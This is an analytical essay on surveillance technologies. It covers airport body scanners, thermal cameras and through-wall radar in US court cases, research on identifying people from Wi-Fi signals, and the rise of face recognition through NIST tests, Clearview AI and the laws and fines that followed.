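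The testers were ordinary auditors who had no special training and had not needed months of laboratory practice. But the figure covers whole checkpoints, so it does not show how often the scanner itself was at fault. In *TSA*, his testimony to a House committee, Inspector General Roth (2015) blamed a mixture of technology, procedures and human error. The figure also does not show that the privacy software had weakened detection, because nobody has published comparable figures for the older machines.

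According to Defense Daily, TSA's new administrator, Peter Neffenger, told the same committee that the scanners worked as designed when staff used them properly. The agency's own covert tests had produced similar failures, but TSA had not passed the results to the department.

This time the homeland security secretary reassigned the agency's acting head and ordered new procedures. Two years later, ABC News quoted a source who put the failure rate in another round of tests at around 80%, according to International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. That may be an improvement, but people outside government can't tell because they don't know whether the tests were equally hard.

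### TSA's defence of the scanners

A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that TSA should have asked for public comments on its use of body scanners. The agency requested comments in 2013 and responded to them in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016). By then, about 793 machines were in use at some 157 airports.

TSA replied that it could not discuss detection in full because the standards were classified. It said that it tested every model in the laboratory and at airports, checked each machine daily, and had found many non-metallic objects that a metal detector would have missed. It argued that a security measure does not have to be foolproof to be useful, and that the scanners were one layer among several, along with dogs, air marshals and locked cockpit doors. It called the scanners the most effective technology available for finding both metallic and non-metallic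 threats on a passenger.

That last claim could be true even if the scanners missed most bombs, because it compares them only with other equipment. A metal detector misses every bomb that contains no metal. But a passenger who hears "most effective" is likely to expect better than 3 successes in 70.

The agency also estimated that the scanners cost about $205 million a year and would pay for themselves if they prevented one attack every 5 to 24 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. This break-even rate does not measure how many attacks the scanners actually prevent. At the detection rate in the leaked tests, a checkpoint would stop about one attacker in 23. For detection alone to reach TSA's break-even rate, attackers would have to make between one and four or five attempts every year.

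Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from deterrence, as TSA partly recognised. Deterrence depends on attackers believing that the machine works, as it does with fake bomb detectors and AI weapons scanners, and that became harder to believe once newspapers had printed the failure rate.

### Why privacy brought a faster change

TSA made the scanners a main screening method in 2010, and by mid-2013 it had removed images of passengers' bodies from every checkpoint. Auditors reported weak detection in 2011, and failure rates were still very high in 2015.

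Passengers could judge the first problem for themselves, because they had seen the sample images and knew whether they had been scanned. A missed weapon is harder to notice, because the officer sees a clear screen and the person carrying the weapon has every reason to keep quiet. Attempts to bomb aircraft are also so rare that a scanner that detected nothing could have the same record of safe flights as a perfect one. The only way to count the misses is to send test items through the scanners, and the government classified those counts.

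The privacy problem was also much easier to solve than the detection problem. One supplier already had the software, Congress could describe the result it wanted in a sentence, and anyone in the queue could check that the screen showed an outline. The change also suited TSA, which no longer needed an officer in a separate room and expected faster queues. Improving detection meant retraining thousands of people and probably searching more passengers by hand, which would have brought back some of the privacy complaints.

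Secrecy about detection serves a purpose because a list of what a scanner misses would help an attacker, but an overall failure rate reveals much less. The leak of one such rate in 2015 led to new leadership and procedures within months, while the classified findings of 2011 had produced no comparable public pressure.

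## Heat cameras, wall-penetrating radar and Wi-Fi sensing

Unlike airport passengers, who know when they are walking into a scanner, people at home cannot tell when someone outside is measuring the heat of their walls or the radio waves passing through their rooms. In 2001 the US Supreme Court set a rule for such devices in a case about a heat camera that revealed very little. Police later bought radar that can detect breathing through a wall, and researchers have since trained software to recognise people by how they disturb Wi-Fi signals.

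### A heat camera in Oregon

In 1991 William Elliott, an agent of the US Department of the Interior, began to suspect that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon. Indoor growers use powerful lamps that give off a lot of heat. At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, Elliott and a colleague scanned the house with a thermal imager for a few minutes from a car across the street.

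A thermal imager records the infrared radiation that nearly all objects emit, and shows warm surfaces as white and cool ones as black. The agents' imager showed that the garage roof and a side wall were warmer than the rest of the house and the neighbouring homes. It did not show people and could not see through walls or windows. The agents used the image, some tips and Kyllo's utility bills to obtain a search warrant, and found more than 100 marijuana plants.

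The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and the police normally need a warrant to search a home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that measuring a home's heat from a public street counts as a search. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the government searches a home when it uses technology to learn anything about the interior that it could otherwise have learned only by going in, at least if the technology is "not in general public use".

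The government argued that the camera had only measured heat on the outside of the house. Scalia replied that a powerful microphone also picks up only sound that has left the building. By that reasoning, listening would be lawful too, and homeowners would have no protection against future devices that could show everything they did indoors. He called the camera "relatively crude" but said the rule had to take account of "more sophisticated systems that are already in use or in development". He had found examples on a Justice Department website, which listed police research projects on seeing through walls with radar and ultrasound, including a "Radar Flashlight".

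The government also argued that the camera had revealed nothing intimate. Scalia answered that a crude imager might show when someone takes her nightly bath, while a much better one might show only that someone had left a closet light on. Officers cannot know what they will see until they look, so they could not use a limit based on intimacy or image sharpness to decide whether they need a warrant.

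Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, said the majority had based its decision on technology that did not yet exist. He argued that the images showed only vague patches of warmth, and that a neighbour might have learned as much by watching where snow melted on the roof. He would have required a warrant only for a device that gave its user the functional equivalent of being inside, and would have left other new technology to legislators.

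Stevens was right about this camera, but his approach would have let police use each new device until a court found it too revealing. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that drawback in 2004, when it unanimously allowed police to use a thermal imager on a suspected grower's home. The court judged the camera by what it could show at the time and left more revealing cameras to later cases.

### Why "general public use" is a weak test

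Stevens also found a flaw in the majority's rule that has become more important since. The threat to privacy grows as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get, but the rule seems to stop protecting people once the equipment is common. The court did not say how common a device must be before that happens. Stevens noted that manufacturers had made close to 1,000 units of the imager in the case, 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor and 5,000 to 6,000 of a competing product, and that anyone could rent one by telephone. Scalia replied only that thermal imaging was not "routine".

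The majority took the idea from an earlier case in which police had spotted marijuana in a fenced garden from an aircraft. The court had reasoned that private flights were common, so the owner could not reasonably expect that nobody would look down. This makes some sense for things that people know about and can guard against, for example by drawing the curtains, but much less for radio waves, which pass through curtains and walls.

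It isn't clear whether a court deciding how common Wi-Fi sensing is should count routers or the software that works out a person's posture from their signals. A prosecutor could argue for counting routers, which are in almost every home, and a defence lawyer for counting the software, which is not. The defence would have the better argument, because the court in Kyllo wanted to preserve the privacy that people had before such devices existed, and a router used only for internet access does not reduce it. That argument will weaken if manufacturers make sensing a standard feature. A later court could still protect homes from common devices, because Scalia's words "at least" leave that possibility open.

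### Police radar before and after 2014

The Range-R, a handheld radar made by L-3 CyTerra, does what the Justice Department's researchers were working towards in 2001. An officer holds it against a wall, and it sends radio waves through. Movement as small as the rise and fall of a chest slightly changes the frequency of the returning waves, which is known as the Doppler effect, so the device can distinguish a breathing person from furniture. It shows that something is moving and how far away it is, but doesn't produce a picture. Casey (2015), in *Police radars that can see through walls worry privacy advocates*, reports that it works through most building materials up to 12 inches thick and can detect breathing from 50 feet away.

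Few people outside law enforcement seem to have known that police were using such radars until 30 December 2014, when a federal appeals court in Denver ruled in Steven Denson's case. Denson had been convicted of armed robbery and had stopped reporting to his probation officer. Officers with an arrest warrant traced him to a house in Wichita, Kansas, used a handheld radar that detected someone inside, and went in. They found Denson and guns he was not allowed to have.

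Neil Gorsuch, who now sits on the Supreme Court, wrote the opinion in *United States v. Denson* (2014). He said that using such a powerful tool without a warrant "poses grave Fourth Amendment questions", but the court upheld Denson's conviction without having to answer them. The officers had enough other reasons to think Denson was at home: he had opened the utility account, he had reported no recent earnings, he was in hiding, and the electricity meter was spinning unusually fast.

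The judges also did not know what the radar could do. After arresting Denson, the officers had searched the house for anyone else who might attack them. They could not have justified the search on that ground if the radar had already shown that he was alone. But the court record did not establish how far into the house the radar could reach or whether it could tell one person from several. The court therefore could not say that the radar had ruled out a second person, which is partly why Denson lost this argument.

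Three weeks later *USA Today* reported how widespread the radars were. According to the ABA Journal's *Feds use radar that can detect movement in homes*, at least 50 law enforcement agencies had them, including the FBI and the US Marshals Service, which had earlier stored thousands of body scans at a Florida courthouse. The New American, a strongly partisan magazine, says in *Police have for years used radar scanners to see into homes* that police had been using them for more than two years. The court file partly supports this, because prosecutors brought the case against Denson in 2013, after the radar search.

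Radar reveals more about a home's interior than the heat camera in Kyllo did, so under the 2001 rule police would normally need a warrant. Even Stevens had treated surveillance through walls as more serious. The Supreme Court had therefore set its rule well before the radars came into use. But courts enforce that rule mainly by excluding evidence when a defendant objects, and a defendant can't object to a search he doesn't know about. If officers scan a house and find nobody home, there may be no prosecution in which the scan could come to light. Requiring police to record and publish each use would have helped more than a better definition of "search".

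The public also reacted long after the capability existed. The government had described the research on a public website in 2001, but people became alarmed only when a judge and a newspaper showed that police were pointing the devices at people's homes.

### How Wi-Fi signals reveal a person

A Wi-Fi signal reaches a receiver by many routes at once. Part of it travels straight from the router, and other parts bounce off walls, furniture and people. At a single frequency *f*, the receiver picks up the sum of these waves:

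signal at time *t* = sum over all paths of *a* × cos(2π*f*(*t* − *d*/*c*))

Here *a* is the strength of the wave on a given path, *d* is the path's length and *c* is the speed of light. When a person moves, some paths become longer or shorter. At 5 gigahertz the wavelength is about 6 centimetres, so if the movement lengthens a reflected path by 3 centimetres, that wave arrives half a cycle later and may weaken a signal it had been strengthening.

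Wi-Fi receivers already measure these effects because they have to correct for them. A router regularly sends a known pattern, and the receiver compares the signal that arrives with that pattern on dozens or hundreds of slightly different frequencies. Engineers call the result channel state information. A series of these measurements changes in a characteristic way when someone walks, waves or breathes, although no single set looks like a picture of the room.

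Researchers then train a model to interpret the changes. They usually film people while recording the Wi-Fi signals, use ordinary vision software to mark their positions and joints in the video, and train the model to predict those marks from the signals alone. After training, they can remove the camera. To recognise individuals, they label each recording with the person's identity instead.

Fewer than 6% of Wi-Fi devices let software extract channel state information, usually after someone has modified the device. But since Wi-Fi 5, phones and laptops have sent routers a compressed version of their measurements so that the router can aim its signal at them. This beamforming feedback is not encrypted, so anyone within range can record it with a normal laptop and free software, without the network's password. One laptop can collect the feedback from every device on the network.

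### Estimating posture

*Can WiFi Estimate Person Pose?* (2019) showed that a model could estimate one person's posture from Wi-Fi signals. *DensePose From WiFi* (Geng, Huang and De la Torre, 2023; first released in December 2022) mapped the body surfaces of several people at once. It used recordings of eight people, up to five at a time, in 16 arrangements of an office and a classroom, with three transmitting and three receiving antennas.

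One measure was how closely the software drew a box around each person. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the camera, the Wi-Fi system scored 43.5 and a system using ordinary images scored 84.7. The comparison favours the image system, because similar vision software had supplied the correct answers. When a box only had to overlap the right area by half, the scores were much closer, at 87.2 and 94.4. The Wi-Fi system usually found people but was poor on details, and it did worst on limbs.

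When the researchers tested the system on a room layout that was not in its training data, its score fell from 43.5 to 27.3. It also made mistakes with unusual postures and with three or more people. Even the higher score may be too high, because the researchers split the video frames randomly between training and testing, and neighbouring frames are almost identical.

The abstract overclaims by calling the performance "comparable" to that of image-based methods. It also calls the method "privacy-preserving", although a system that takes no photographs can still reveal what someone is doing in the bathroom, and the introduction suggests using the method to "identify suspicious behaviors at home".

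A newer system by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), described in *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback*, does better in unfamiliar rooms and uses only the unencrypted feedback signals. They recorded eight people doing 12 activities, such as squatting and side kicking, in two laboratories and a corridor. They also reported how well a program would do if it always gave the same answer regardless of the signals.

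| Task | Same answer every time | Zhang and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
| Name the activity | 10.7% correct | 90.2% correct |
| Locate 17 joints | 12.9 cm average error | 8.6 cm average error |
| Draw the body's outline | 65.6% overlap | 70.6% overlap |

The system is very good at naming activities, but its outlines, which score 70.6%, are only slightly better than drawing the same average figure every time. When the researchers trained it in two of the spaces and tested it in the third, it still named 87% to 88% of activities correctly. However, they used the same equipment layout in each space, with the person standing between two parallel links. They also rearranged the routers' antennas and made the routers request feedback 30 times a second. A neighbour who could only listen to the routers' signals would not have these advantages.

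### Recognising individuals

In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany tested whether feedback signals could identify people by their walk. They recorded 197 volunteers and got usable feedback data for 161 of them. Each person walked normally through the test area 40 times, for about four seconds each time, while antennas recorded from four positions, one of them in the next room. A simple model trained on 80% of the walks correctly identified the walker in 99.5% of the rest, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. The same kind of model was correct only 82.4% of the time when it used channel state information, which is more detailed.

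The model could still recognise people reliably when they carried a backpack or a crate, or walked faster. But a model trained on one antenna position and tested on another was usually right less than 5% of the time. The best such result was just over 25%, for two antennas at the same spot but different heights. In a real café, the devices that send feedback are mostly the customers' phones and laptops, which move all the time.

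The researchers also checked whether the model had learned something about the recording session instead of the person. Given recordings of the empty room, it rarely identified the volunteer who came just before or after, which suggests that it had not simply learned the state of the room. But each volunteer took part for an hour at most and probably wore the same clothes and shoes in the training and test recordings, so nobody knows whether the model would recognise them a month later.

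*ARGUS* (Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for caution. The study used existing recordings of 154 people, mostly sitting, standing or lying still in a small room. Its model identified the right person 85% of the time from 60 seconds of channel state information. But when it was wrong on a six-second recording, it named someone with an adjacent participant number 62% of the time, against about 1% by chance. People with adjacent numbers probably came to the laboratory one after the other, so the model may have learned partly from conditions that changed during the day.

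### What fails outside the laboratory

Bhatia and colleagues also tested their method on recordings of six people in three rooms. The model had to identify exactly which of them were present. It was right about 95% of the time in rooms it had trained in, and 14% to 28% of the time in a new room. *From User Recognition to Activity Counting (2026)* attributes this kind of failure to differences between devices, bodies and surroundings. *FuseFi (2025)* reports that it is also still difficult to recognise the activities of people who were not in the training data.

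A new room is less of an obstacle for someone who controls it, because they can collect labelled recordings there. When Bhatia and colleagues added about 19 minutes of such recordings (376 clips of three seconds each) to the training data, accuracy rose to between 82% and 93%.

Strangers are a harder problem because the Karlsruhe model matches everyone who walks past to one of its 161 volunteers. Suppose 1,000 people pass a café and the model has been trained on 50 of them. At 99.5% accuracy it would name nearly all of the 50 correctly, but it would also give a wrong name to each of the other 950. A practical system would have to detect when someone is not enrolled. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by leaving 31 people out of the training data. When they compared a random enrolled person with a random stranger, their model's confidence score was higher for the enrolled person only about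 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Most of these tests also involved one person at a time. *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification (2026)* reports that attempts to tell several walkers apart by their gait with the ESP32, a very cheap Wi-Fi chip, failed.

### The standard, the products and the rules

The IEEE, the engineering association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, has made sensing an official function of Wi-Fi. Its 802.11bf amendment covers sensing in unlicensed bands between 1 and 7.125 gigahertz and above 45 gigahertz (IEEE, 2025). The IEEE expects people to use it for home security, care of the elderly and saving energy. In *IEEE 802.11bf*, Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues also mention detecting whether a user is present.

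Todt and colleagues say the planned standard had no privacy protections. In its press release about their work, KIT (2025) called for safeguards in the "forthcoming" standard. But the IEEE had published the standard on 26 September 2025, more than two weeks before the conference where the researchers presented their results. New Atlas's *Ordinary Wi-Fi can identify people with nearly 100% accuracy* still described the standard as upcoming and as one of the last good chances to build in protection.

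Changing 802.11bf would not have solved the problem, because the unencrypted feedback comes from older standards that a huge number of devices already follow. This is the late half of Collingridge's dilemma, when people understand a technology's harm but the technology has become hard to change. Todt and colleagues found that sending feedback less often barely reduced accuracy. Adding noise to the signals can slow the network, and encrypting the feedback could make new devices incompatible with old ones.

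Products on sale are advertised as doing much less than the experimental systems did. In 2025 Comcast, an American broadband company, introduced a feature that alerts customers when something moves in their home. The technology has also spread beyond a few enthusiasts. *CREWS (2026)* cites a paper on bringing Wi-Fi sensing to millions of ordinary devices for home monitoring. A customer who agrees to a motion alarm may not realise that similar measurements could, with different software, show what she is doing or who is visiting her.

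In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts the police but not a landlord, an employer or a broadband company. If a company already holds the data, the police may ask for it instead of scanning the house. Prosecutors could cite an older ruling that police did not need a warrant to get someone's dialled numbers from a telephone company, although a 2018 decision on mobile phone location records weakened that argument.

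European law is broader. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of biometric data to identify people, whatever sensor collects it, and the Karlsruhe researchers told their volunteers that the recordings were biometric data of this kind. The EU AI Act's rules on remote biometric identification also cover sensors other than cameras. But both sets of rules apply only when someone uses the data to identify people, and that use is hard to discover when the equipment looks like any other router. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities, so it may not help someone whose partner monitors her at home.

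### Underestimated by some, overclaimed by others

Todt told Physics World that the technology "turns every router into a potential means for surveillance". That is fair if surveillance means finding out whether someone is at home and moving about. The published experiments do not come close to showing that a stranger could put a laptop outside any building and name the people inside, so the claim is exaggerated if it means that. Face recognition is far more practical for identifying people in a public place.

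People who live or work where someone else controls the network have the most reason to worry. That person can leave the router in one place, record the same few people for months and use their phones to tell who is present. This avoids much of the difficulty that Wi-Fi sensing has with new rooms, new positions and strangers. A broadband company could do the same in millions of homes, which would give it far more training data than any university has. No public evidence shows that one has tried to identify its customers this way, but the laboratory failures are weak evidence that it couldn't.

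Lawmakers could act now without predicting how accurate identification through walls will become. They could require a warrant whenever police use a device to learn what is happening inside a home, even if the device is common, and require companies to get separate consent before using Wi-Fi signals for anything beyond communication. These rules would impose little burden if identification through walls never becomes reliable, since few people would want to use it.

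## Face recognition from failed trials to mass use

In 2001 face recognition worked about as well on the street as Wi-Fi identification does now. Companies nevertheless offered it to the police in Tampa, Florida, for picking criminals out of a crowd. It failed, and the city stopped using it. Later software could do what the companies had promised, and by 2020 hundreds of American police forces were using it to search billions of photographs, mostly without the public's knowledge.

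### The Super Bowl and the streets of Tampa

On 28 January 2001, cameras at the Super Bowl, American football's championship game, scanned people coming through the turnstiles. Time's *Welcome to the Snooper Bowl* says the system secretly checked all 72,000 spectators against a database of potential troublemakers. The installer, Graphco Technologies, announced in a press release preserved by the Politech mailing list that criminals were "No Longer Another Face in the Tampa Stadium Crowd".

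The software reported 19 matches. According to Vice's *That Time the Super Bowl Secretly Used Facial Recognition Software on Fans*, police said these were people with outstanding warrants. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that none of the matches involved a serious criminal, and IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals, later wrote that the system had identified no criminals. People were alarmed anyway, and Jane Castor, then a Tampa police sergeant, remembered "a great deal of concern" about Big Brother.

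A few months later the city accepted a free trial of face recognition for Ybor City, its nightlife district. The police began scanning on 29 June with several dozen cameras and Visionics' FaceIt program. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) got the operators' logs under Florida's open-records law, and *Drawing a Blank* (Stanley and Steinhardt, 2002) describes them.

The surviving entries cover four days in July, when the system raised 14 alarms, all of them false. Two matched a passer-by with someone of the opposite sex. The later log sheets are blank, possibly because the police had raised the threshold, the similarity score at which the software sounds an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses, as does a lower sensitivity setting on an Evolv scanner.

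Even perfect software would have missed nearly everyone, because an operator had to zoom in on each face by hand. On one Friday night the operator captured 457 faces in a district that drew about 125,000 visitors. The police stopped using the system on 11 August 2001 and blamed a reorganisation that would have required them to train new officers. They dropped it for good in 2003, because in two years it had not recognised anyone they were looking for, according to Security Sales' *Tampa Police Nix Facial Recognition* (2003). In a trial at Boston's Logan airport, false alarms were so frequent that each workstation needed at least two people, according to a contractor's report quoted by the ACLU.

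### An argument that expired

Stanley and Steinhardt argued that police would abuse the cameras, as officers in Michigan had abused a database to stalk women and threaten motorists. They also argued that the cameras did not work, and asked other cities to reject the technology for that reason. When Reason (2002) asked about software that did work, Stanley called the discussion "science fiction, which is not our line of work."

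The failure seems to have eased public concern, though the evidence is indirect. Protesters in Ybor City had complained that the cameras put them in a police line-up for walking down the street. Once the logs became public, the cameras looked more like a waste of police time than a threat. The attacks of 11 September 2001 also made many Americans more willing to accept surveillance, and several airports tried face recognition soon afterwards.

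Tampa stopped using its cameras by not renewing its agreement with the supplier, and that decision set no rule for the next system. IAPP reports that by 2010 the city's police were photographing drivers at traffic stops and comparing the photos with 7.5 million mug shots. They had made more than 500 arrests that way. The software had improved, and the task was also much easier because an officer can photograph a driver from close up and in reasonable light.

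### How software compares two faces

Programs like FaceIt measured features that engineers had chosen, such as nose length, jaw angle and the distance between the eyes. Shadows, smiles or glasses could distort the measurements.

Modern systems use a neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers as it learns from examples. Developers train it on a huge collection of photographs labelled by person. The network turns each face into a vector, which is a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Whenever it gives two photographs of the same person very different vectors, or two people similar ones, the training procedure adjusts it slightly. Eventually photographs of one person end up close together even if the lighting, expression and angle differ. To compare faces *a* and *b*, the software can calculate

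distance = √[(*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + … + (*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ)²]

and declare a match if the distance is below a chosen limit. Many systems use a similarity score instead, which works the same way except that a match needs a high number.

The network can compare people who were not in its training data, so a single photograph is enough to add someone to a database. The Karlsruhe Wi-Fi model needed many recordings of each person it had to recognise.

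The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition programs on photographs that the developers have never seen. Grother (2026), one of the scientists who run the tests, illustrates the programs' improvement in the talk *Face Recognition* with two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2014 gave the two pictures a similarity score that 48% of pairs of different people would also reach. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach.

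### NIST's error rates from 2014 to 2026

NIST published results in April 2014 for algorithms that companies had submitted the previous October. Four years later it repeated the test exactly. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports both sets of results and a larger test with 12 million people. The table shows how often the most accurate algorithm missed someone who was in the database.

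| Algorithms submitted | People in the database | Right person not ranked first | Right person missed when only 1 search in 1,000 may give a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 1.6 million | 4.1% | 9.7% |
| June 2018 | 1.6 million | 0.23% | 1.6% |
| June 2018 | 12 million | 0.45% | 10.7% |

Misses in the first column fell by about 94% in five years, and at least 28 companies had algorithms that beat the best one from 2013. Grother and colleagues credit neural networks and call the change an "industrial revolution". They warn that the results apply to good portraits, and that error rates for weaker products exceeded 50% in some tests.

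Accuracy has improved steadily since then. In February 2023 the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in NIST's test with 12 million mug shots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC, with false alarms limited to one search in 1,000. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in NIST's mug shot tests and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% in a year, but it didn't give the error rates.

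Grother told his audience in June 2026 that a search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the new picture is unaltered and reasonably clear. He had put his own 2004 portrait in a database with photographs of 12 million other people, and current algorithms ranked it first when he searched with a 2014 photograph of himself in full profile.

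Children remain difficult to recognize because their faces change quickly. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI failed to match 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men to stored photographs taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers.

### False matches in a database of 12 million

A tiny error rate can still produce many false matches, because a search compares one face with everyone in the database. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of different people in a million, the rate Apple claims for unlocking an iPhone by face. A stranger who picks up the phone is compared only with its owner, so he is very unlikely to unlock it.

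Now suppose the police use the same setting to search a database of 12 million people for a man who isn't in it:

expected false matches = 12,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 12

If software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search of 12 million people has a more than 99.999% chance of producing at least one false match, and would typically give the police about a dozen innocent people who look like the suspect. Limiting false alarms to one search in 1,000 would require a false match rate of one pair in 12 billion. A setting that strict also rejects many correct matches. In the 2018 test with 12 million people, Microsoft's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in only 0.45% of searches, but it missed the right person in 15.8% of searches under the strict setting.

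The calculation assumes that everyone is equally easy to confuse with a stranger, but the risk varies widely. Grother reported results for one algorithm at a setting intended to give two false alarms per 1,000 searches. In searches for East Asian women, it wrongly returned another East Asian woman about one time in 16. The corresponding rate for Eastern European men was about one in 1,300. Every algorithm has trouble distinguishing twins and siblings.

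Police often avoid the strict setting by asking for a fixed number of candidates, perhaps eight, and having an officer compare the pictures. The software then returns eight people even if none of them resembles the suspect. If the suspect is not in the database, the algorithm has, in Grother's words, a false alarm rate of 100%, and only the officer can prevent a mistake. But people are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces, and the best algorithms now do it much better than most people.

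### Clearview AI becomes known

Hoan Ton-That, an Australian programmer, and Richard Schwartz, a former aide to New York's mayor Rudy Giuliani, founded Clearview AI in 2017. The company's software copied photographs from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other websites without asking the people in them. It turned each face into a vector and stored the vector with the address of the page the photograph came from. A police officer could upload a picture of a stranger and get back similar faces with links, which often led to a name.

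Larger companies could have built this earlier. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that Google had built a face search tool and decided not to release it.

On 18 January 2020 the journalist Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that Clearview had more than three billion images and that, by the company's account, over 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the past year. When Hill asked officers to search for her face, the company noticed and called them to ask whether they were talking to the press.

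Public alarm therefore came well after the technology had become good enough. NIST had published its "industrial revolution" results 14 months earlier, with little public reaction. Hill's article made clear to people that a stranger could find their name from a snapshot, which they could not have learned from engineers' error rates.

Clearview had a real capability but exaggerated it. It told police forces that it had identified a man who caused a bomb scare by leaving rice cookers on the New York subway in 2019. The New York police said Clearview had played no part in the case. The company first submitted its algorithm to NIST in 2021. The algorithm scored well, but Clearview's earliest customers had bought it without an independent test.

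Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces") puts Clearview's database at 60 billion images. If the software wrongly matched one picture in a million, each search would return about 60,000 wrong pictures, so Clearview needs a very strict threshold for matches. But users can lower it. In Grother's example, a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, and the user lowers it to 42 and gets two "leads".

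### City bans, the Illinois law and European fines

In May 2019, before Clearview was widely known, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Boston followed in June 2020, and that September Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses that serve the public. These bans apply regardless of how accurate the software is. But a city can control only what happens under its authority, so federal agents can still use face recognition to search for its residents.

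Illinois happened to have a stronger law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face and lets people sue companies that don't. The ACLU sued Clearview under this law. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private businesses nationwide and, for five years, to public agencies in Illinois.

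A separate class action sought money, but Clearview did not have enough to pay. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gives the people in the database a 23% stake in the company, then worth an estimated $51.75 million. They therefore benefit if Clearview grows by selling more searches of their faces.

Europe relied on data protection law. *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview* (Euronews, 2021) reported that privacy groups had filed complaints against Clearview in several countries that year. In 2022, Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million, and Britain fined it £7.5 million. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and says the law does not apply to it. Vlačihová calls the case a test of whether Europe can enforce its privacy rights, and says it is going badly.

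A tribunal cancelled the British fine in 2023 because Clearview's clients were foreign law enforcement agencies, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company now argues its technology does not monitor anyone's behaviour. The argument matters because British data law covers some foreign companies only if they monitor people in Britain. Clearview also says that an order to delete its data could end its business.

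Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security camera footage. The ban depends on how the database is built, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that its advertising was modest or its system highly accurate. The ban does not clearly stop anyone from searching a database that already exists. Regulators would also find the ban as hard to enforce as the fines if the company has no European staff or assets.

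None of these measures needed a false claim, so they could reach a product that worked.

### Police and immigration use in 2025 and 2026

Police now have the working face recognition that Tampa wanted. London's Metropolitan Police park camera vans in busy streets and compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025 they scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests after deployments. They counted ten false alerts, about one for every 300,000 faces, and eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The figures do not show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised.

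In New Orleans, a private camera network sent police live alerts about wanted people for about two years, although a 2022 city ordinance allowed face recognition only in narrower circumstances. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025.

In 2025 agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to check the faces of people on the street against government records. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told the committee that it treats a match as "definitive" and that an agent may disregard a birth certificate. In September 2025 ICE agreed to pay Clearview $3.75 million. Techdirt discusses a leaked document from July 2026 that lists face recognition apps among dozens of surveillance tools available across the agency.

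Smaller agencies have adopted the technology with little public attention. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) found that the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts. The bureau wanted the accounts to search for missing people, but it could also use them to identify anyone in the database.

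A match may also soon reveal more than a name. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a Clearview tool that could follow a match with automated research into the person's background and associates.

### What rising accuracy does to each objection

Some people object to face recognition because it makes mistakes, others because it identifies people correctly, and many for both reasons. More accurate software addresses only the first objection.

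The best-known mistakes are wrongful arrests. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after software matched a poor picture from a shop's camera with his old driving licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey after a similar error in 2019. In both cases the police treated a lead as strong evidence.

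More accurate software makes a wrong match less likely in each search, but it may not reduce the total number of wrong matches. If the error rate falls to a tenth of what it was and the police run a hundred times as many searches, they will get ten times as many wrong matches. Mistakes may also become harder to spot. When the person the police want isn't in the database, a good algorithm searching millions of photos finds the strangers who look most like him. A witness who then picks one of them from a photo line-up adds little evidence, since the software chose that stranger for his resemblance. Detroit agreed in 2024 that its officers would no longer arrest people on a face recognition match alone, or on a match followed only by such a line-up.

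Error rates can also remain unequal as they improve. If every group's error rate falls by 90%, a group that had 80 times another group's false match rate still does. But each member of that group is much less likely to be falsely matched than before, as long as the number of searches doesn't rise.

Accuracy can become a reason to permit face recognition. Virginia effectively barred local police from using it in 2021. A year later, the state allowed them to use software that identifies people correctly at least 98% of the time in a NIST evaluation and performs similarly across demographic groups. Leading products could already meet the accuracy requirement. Lawmakers who object only to errors have little reason to refuse a product that passes such a test.

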